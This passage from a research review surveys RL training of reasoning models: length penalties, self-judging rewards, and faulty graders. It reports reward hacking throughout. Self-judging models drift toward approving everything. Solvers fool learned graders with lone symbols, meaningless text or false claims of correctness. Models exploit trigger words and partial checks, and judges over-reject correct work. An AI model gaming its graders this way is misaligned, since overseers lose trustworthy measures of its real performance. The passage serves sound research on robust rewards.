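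The best trace length depends on whether the model's answer comes from a single sample or a majority vote. As traces got longer, the student's most common answer to a problem was correct more often, but a growing share of its samples gave some other answer. Single-sample accuracy (pass@1) therefore peaked at an intermediate length, while majority-vote accuracy kept improving. A length penalty tuned for pass@1 may make voting less accurate.

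Hard problems can also need longer traces than easy ones. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 27.4% to 35.6% as its traces grew, with no peak in the range tested. Nohara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength varied with the method and the model, so their results don't provide a general target length. Deng and colleagues found that the 7B student's accuracy began to fall when a length reward cut its responses below 70% of their original length, but DLER cut the same student's responses to 31% of their original length without reducing accuracy.

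### Which text disappears

None of the three main studies measured whether the lost text contained useful checks or redundant ones. Arora and Zanette report only length and accuracy, as do Nohara and colleagues. Liu and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however" in responses to AIME problems. The count fell from 85 to 28 per correct response and from 361 to 81 per incorrect one. The model hesitated less, but the counts don't show whether any of the lost hesitations would have caught an error.

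Cheng and colleagues come closer with their measure of text before and after the first correct answer. The table below covers three of the six methods they compared. ThinkPrune uses reinforcement learning with increasingly strict token limits, O1-Pruner rewards solutions shorter than the original model's, and their own LC-R1 removes everything after the first correct answer from the training traces. Combining their average lengths with their average shares gives a rough estimate of what each method removed, per 100 tokens of the original student's output:

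| Student | Method | Up to first correct answer | After it | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 59 | 41 | – |
| 7B | ThinkPrune | 66 | 20 | +1.6% |
| 7B | O1-Pruner | 46 | 20 | −2.8% |
| 7B | LC-R1 | 52 | 2 | −1.8% |
| 1.5B | None | 56 | 44 | – |
| 1.5B | ThinkPrune | 45 | 24 | +1.3% |
| 1.5B | O1-Pruner | 50 | 14 | +0.9% |
| 1.5B | LC-R1 | 47 | 1 | −2.1% |

ThinkPrune and O1-Pruner both removed a larger share of the text after the correct answer than of the text before it, although neither targets rechecks. LC-R1 removed nearly all the text after the correct answer, and both students lost some accuracy. A model without the answer key cannot tell which of its answers is correct, so learning to stop at its first answer may also prevent it from fixing wrong ones.

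On easy problems, a length reward can remove almost all checking. After Deng and colleagues trained the 7B student with GRPO and a length reward, words such as "wait" and "check" appeared once every 814 tokens on GSM8K instead of once every 105. Responses also became much shorter, so the number of these words per response fell from about 13 to fewer than one. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. On AIME, the spacing grew only from 85 to 99 tokens, and accuracy did not fall. The length reward also gave some credit to short wrong answers, but removing that credit left GSM8K accuracy at about 86%.

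Deng and colleagues then added a penalty for responses with unusually few of these words. GSM8K accuracy recovered to 92.7%, and the model used 35% fewer tokens than the original student. Some of the lost checks were probably useful. However, the responses were also twice as long as those from the model trained with the length reward alone, and the extra length could explain part of the recovery.

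In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5B student with RLOO and penalized correct responses for using many reflection words. This raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 5.6 points and cut length by 30%. Arora and Zanette's length penalty, retrained on the same data, gained 1.4 points and cut length by 58%, while combining the two penalties gained 5.8 points and cut length by 53%. All tests had a limit of 16,000 tokens, which favours models that finish sooner. The result also conflicts with the experiment by Kim, Luo and colleagues, in which penalizing words of doubt lowered the 7B student's accuracy. Word counts may be too crude to resolve this conflict, since a "wait" that catches a sign error counts the same as one that confirms that 1 + 1 is 2.

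## When the model's own verdict becomes the reward

Nearly every reward so far depends on an answer key, including the rewards for verdicts and for short solutions. Many tasks, such as writing proofs or essays, have no key. A language model can judge the results instead, and the easiest one to use is the model being trained. That model can then earn more reward by approving more of its own work, even if the work hasn't improved. Using a separate model as the grader avoids this problem, but the solver can still learn to produce bad work that the grader approves.

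### Two ways to raise the reward

Suppose a model judges its own solutions and each approval earns a reward of 1. As before, p is the share of correct solutions, a the false-rejection rate and r the error recall. The average reward is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − r)

When an answer key scores the verdicts, the average reward is p(1 − a) + (1 − p)·r. Only the last factor differs from the average without a key, but this change means that catching errors raises the reward instead of lowering it.

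Suppose a model solves 60% of problems (p = 0.6), rejects 10% of its correct solutions (a = 0.1) and rejects 70% of its wrong ones (r = 0.7). If each solution it approves earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.66. Raising solving accuracy p by one percentage point adds 0.006 to that average, and lowering error recall r by one point adds 0.004. The gain from better solving is proportional to r − a, so it shrinks as the model approves more of its errors. Once the model approves everything, the reward is 1 at any level of accuracy and every advantage is zero.

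The gradient has the same two parts. If s(y) is the model's probability of approving its solution y, the expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) · s(y), and

∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) · s(y) + Σ π(y | x) · ∇s(y)

The first sum makes approved solutions more likely, and the second makes the model more likely to approve whatever it already writes. The second sum is zero when the reward comes from an answer key or a frozen judge, because that reward does not depend on the parameters being trained.

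Subtracting a baseline does not stop the update from favouring approval of wrong solutions. If eight checks of a wrong solution give five approvals and three rejections, the leave-one-out advantages are +0.43 for each approval and −0.71 for each rejection. A trainer can leave the verdict's tokens out of the update, but the solver and the judge share their weights, so training the solver can still change the judge.

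### Always-yes collapse in Soft-SVeRL

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting failure always-yes collapse. The paper studies it in Command R7B, a 7B model from Cohere that is not one of DeepSeek's distilled models. The task was to follow instructions about length, format or forbidden words. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a judge answered them for each response. A response earned the full reward for passing every item and partial credit for passing some.

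The team measured real progress with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check exactly. When the model judged its own responses without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps while its measured reward rose.

This fall seems to have come from the judge sharing weights with the model being trained, not from poor judging alone. With a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, so training neither helped nor hurt, though this run was only half as long. Stronger frozen judges worked well. After 200 steps, the model reached 82.4% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 84.0% with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 87.2% with exact rules.

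Dash and colleagues then added four safeguards to self-judging:

- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each checklist item three or eight times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains on verdicts about responses whose correct labels are known.
- **Replay.** It trains on verdicts about its own recent responses, using its votes as labels. With eight votes, six or more approvals count as a pass and three or fewer as a fail. The method ignores items with four or five.
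- **A penalty on approvals.** If a response fails the checklist as a whole, training lowers the probability of "yes" on every item that received at least one approval.

The table shows the effect of successive changes, each after 100 steps.

| Setup | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.6 |
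| Replay added | 76.3 |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.0 |

A strong penalty did worse than a weak one, probably because it also suppressed correct approvals. Each later change added less than one point, or roughly four prompts, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. These runs were only a quarter as long as the one that lost 19 points, so they do not show that the safeguards prevent collapse in longer runs. All four versions also use labelled examples, so they still need a small answer key.

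Splitting the judgment into checklist items helped weaker judges. GPT-OSS-20B approved only 48% of the responses that met every instruction when it judged them as a whole, but approved 87% of the individual items that a response satisfied. Training with its checklist verdicts reached 84.2% after 500 steps, compared with 80.8% for its overall verdicts. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, overall verdicts did slightly better.

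### Graders that see the correct answer

The fixed rules that usually grade mathematics answers make errors too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common rule-based graders on answers from DeepSeek's 32B distilled model, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. Answers the rules accepted were correct more than 99% of the time. But the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on Skywork-OR1's training problems. For example, they might not match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or 0.5π with 90°. Such errors affected stronger models more because those models solved more problems with complicated answers.

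A model can recover some of these rejected answers. Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5-7B base model, which was not distilled, with a two-step grader. Rules graded each answer first, then DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model rechecked the rejected ones, using the correct answer as a reference. Average accuracy over six benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. But in the JustRL experiments, a more tolerant answer checker lowered accuracy, so recognizing correct answers better does not always help.

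The team then fine-tuned the 1.5B student to be a better grader. It now accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But after about 450 steps of training a solver with this grader's verdicts as the reward, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the solver fell steeply. The solver had learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of meaningless text, which the grader accepted. Accuracy then collapsed, and even the best checkpoint, from before the collapse, averaged only 55.6%.

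Huang and colleagues used 471 problems to test how easily such tricks fool different graders. The table shows how often each grader accepted a bad answer. The "false assurance" column covers openings that claim the answer is correct.

| Grader | Lone symbol or empty answer | Meaningless text | False assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| 1.5B student, fine-tuned to grade | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
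| 7B student | 22.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 32B student | 7.0% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning made the grader more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with two of these three tricks. The original student was also easy to fool, yet the solver never exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the solver was too weak to find tricks that would fool it. If so, a run without visible exploitation does not prove that a grader is safe, because a stronger solver might find them.

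The most robust grader, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning makes it easier for a misleading answer to influence the verdict. That is a concern for distilled models, which reason at length before they judge.

### Errors that slow learning and errors that ruin it

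Random grading errors do little harm, as Hou's runs with flipped scores showed. In theory, learning can succeed as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (r > a in the notation above). Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because a model can learn the pattern.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built specific errors into an exact grader. They trained two non-distilled models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With the original exact grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

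| Error in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common notation | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Ends lower still |
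| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

When the grader wrongly rejected correct answers, learning mostly just slowed, because the model could find ways to avoid being rejected. For example, when the grader rejected English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage because the model learned to produce more of them. With the grader that accepted close answers, nearly every rollout earned a reward by step 50, which left little to learn from.

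The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different kinds of solution. After "Certainly", the model usually continued with ordinary arithmetic. After "python", it wrote code and made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the true advantage over rollouts that contain the trigger. If 20% of all rollouts are correct but only 5% of those with the trigger are, the average is negative. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their average was negative and to a plateau if it was positive.

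By this reasoning, a model that judges itself is at particular risk, because it may approve the mistakes it tends to make.

The overall error rate did not predict the damage. Accepting close answers on only one side of the correct value let through fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, but did more damage because it pushed the model towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

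Using the exact grader in one step out of ten was enough to overcome most of the plateaus. In the collapsing case, this only delayed the collapse, but using the exact grader in every second step prevented it. The model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the steps with the exact grader.

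A trainer cannot find wrongly accepted answers by studying the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases with identical rewards, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. Training proceeds identically in both, so no analysis of its rewards, samples or gradients can distinguish them.

Their experiment shows how far reward and accuracy can diverge. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, which is not a distilled reasoning model, to replace digits in a sequence, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong sequence with the correct ending, and the model learned to copy it. After GRPO training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

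Moya and colleagues then checked a random quarter of the accepted answers against the correct answers and used the errors they found to push the model away from similar answers. Accuracy rose to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer. Checking a quarter was enough because the model was exploiting one simple, frequent error. Rarer or more varied errors would probably need more checks.

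### Judges that reject correct work

Training can also make a model too ready to find fault. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that the same reward scheme can cause either failure, depending on the size of the reward for each verdict. They trained two small code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini (neither a distilled reasoning model), to judge Python functions. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even if the function had a bug. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed.

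On a buggy function, the verdict with the higher average reward depends on how often the model finds such inputs. The Qwen model succeeded 73.5% of the time before reinforcement learning. If the reward for "correct" is 1, the reward for a successful "buggy" verdict must therefore exceed 1/0.735, or about 1.36, for "buggy" to have the higher average. Bottman and Oblomkov divide the average reward for "buggy" by the reward for "correct". When this ratio was 0.95, both models ended up approving nearly everything. Across all their tasks, which also included logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended this way.

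But a high ratio taught the models to reject correct functions. Before training, the Qwen model judged 80% of correct functions to be correct, and Phi judged 74% to be. After training with a ratio of 2, these shares were 79% and 78%, but with a ratio of 3, they fell to 45% and 52%. Each model uses the same parameters and the same two verdicts for faulty and correct functions, so an update that makes "buggy" more likely on faulty functions also makes it more likely on correct ones. These results come from one run per setting.

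The calculation assumes RLOO's advantages, up to a constant factor. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that, on one of the logic tasks, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would move the break-even point to equal rewards for the two verdicts. The choice between RLOO and GRPO can therefore affect which verdict training favors when the rewards differ.

On the same task, models that collapsed into bluffing still had an internal signal of the truth. A probe trained before reinforcement learning separated the two kinds of puzzle well, even though the models now gave nearly every puzzle the same verdict.

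Over-rejection can also come from training data in which every example contains an error. In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen model only on buggy functions, and within 30 steps it called every correct function buggy. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, found a milder version in models that repair code. They used GRPO to train three Qwen models (4B, 9B and 27B), none of them distilled by DeepSeek, only on buggy programs. The reward was 1 if the repaired program passed its tests. They then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs.

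| Model | Left unchanged: before training | Test reward only | Test reward and precise edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 9B | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27B | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

Training on the test reward made all three models change more correct programs, although they broke slightly fewer of them. When training also rewarded edits that fix the bug without changing unrelated lines (last column), the models left correct programs alone much more often, even though they still saw no correct programs in training. They repaired about as many buggy programs as before. A model that learns to retry using only wrong first attempts could also become biased toward changing correct ones.

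*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) addresses a similar issue in mathematics, where a model may declare a problem unsolvable. If a correct declaration earns 1 and a false one earns 0, declaring never scores lower than a failed attempt, and training can lead the model to reject every problem. The remedy is a penalty of 0.5 for a false declaration. If u is the probability that the problem is unsolvable, declaring earns u − 0.5(1 − u) on average, which is positive only when u is above one third. A larger penalty made the results worse.

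Only one of these experiments used a distilled student, and its result is less clear than it looks. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) used GRPO to train DeepSeek's later 8B student, based on Qwen3-8B, to judge mathematical statements from research papers. Half the statements had deliberate errors. The reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. After training, the model wrongly rejected 51.5% of 200 true statements, up from 38.5%, which Bottman and Oblomkov cite as an example of over-rejection.

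The original student often ran out of tokens before it gave a verdict. The published rates imply that it rejected 77 of the 200 true statements, accepted 42 and gave no verdict on 81, so it rejected 65% of those it judged. After training, it judged all 200 and rejected 103, or 51.5%. Total rejections rose because the student now finished its checks, even though it was less likely to reject a true statement that it judged. It also rejected 79% of the false statements, up from 38%, so its verdicts had become informative, though it still rejected about half of the true statements.
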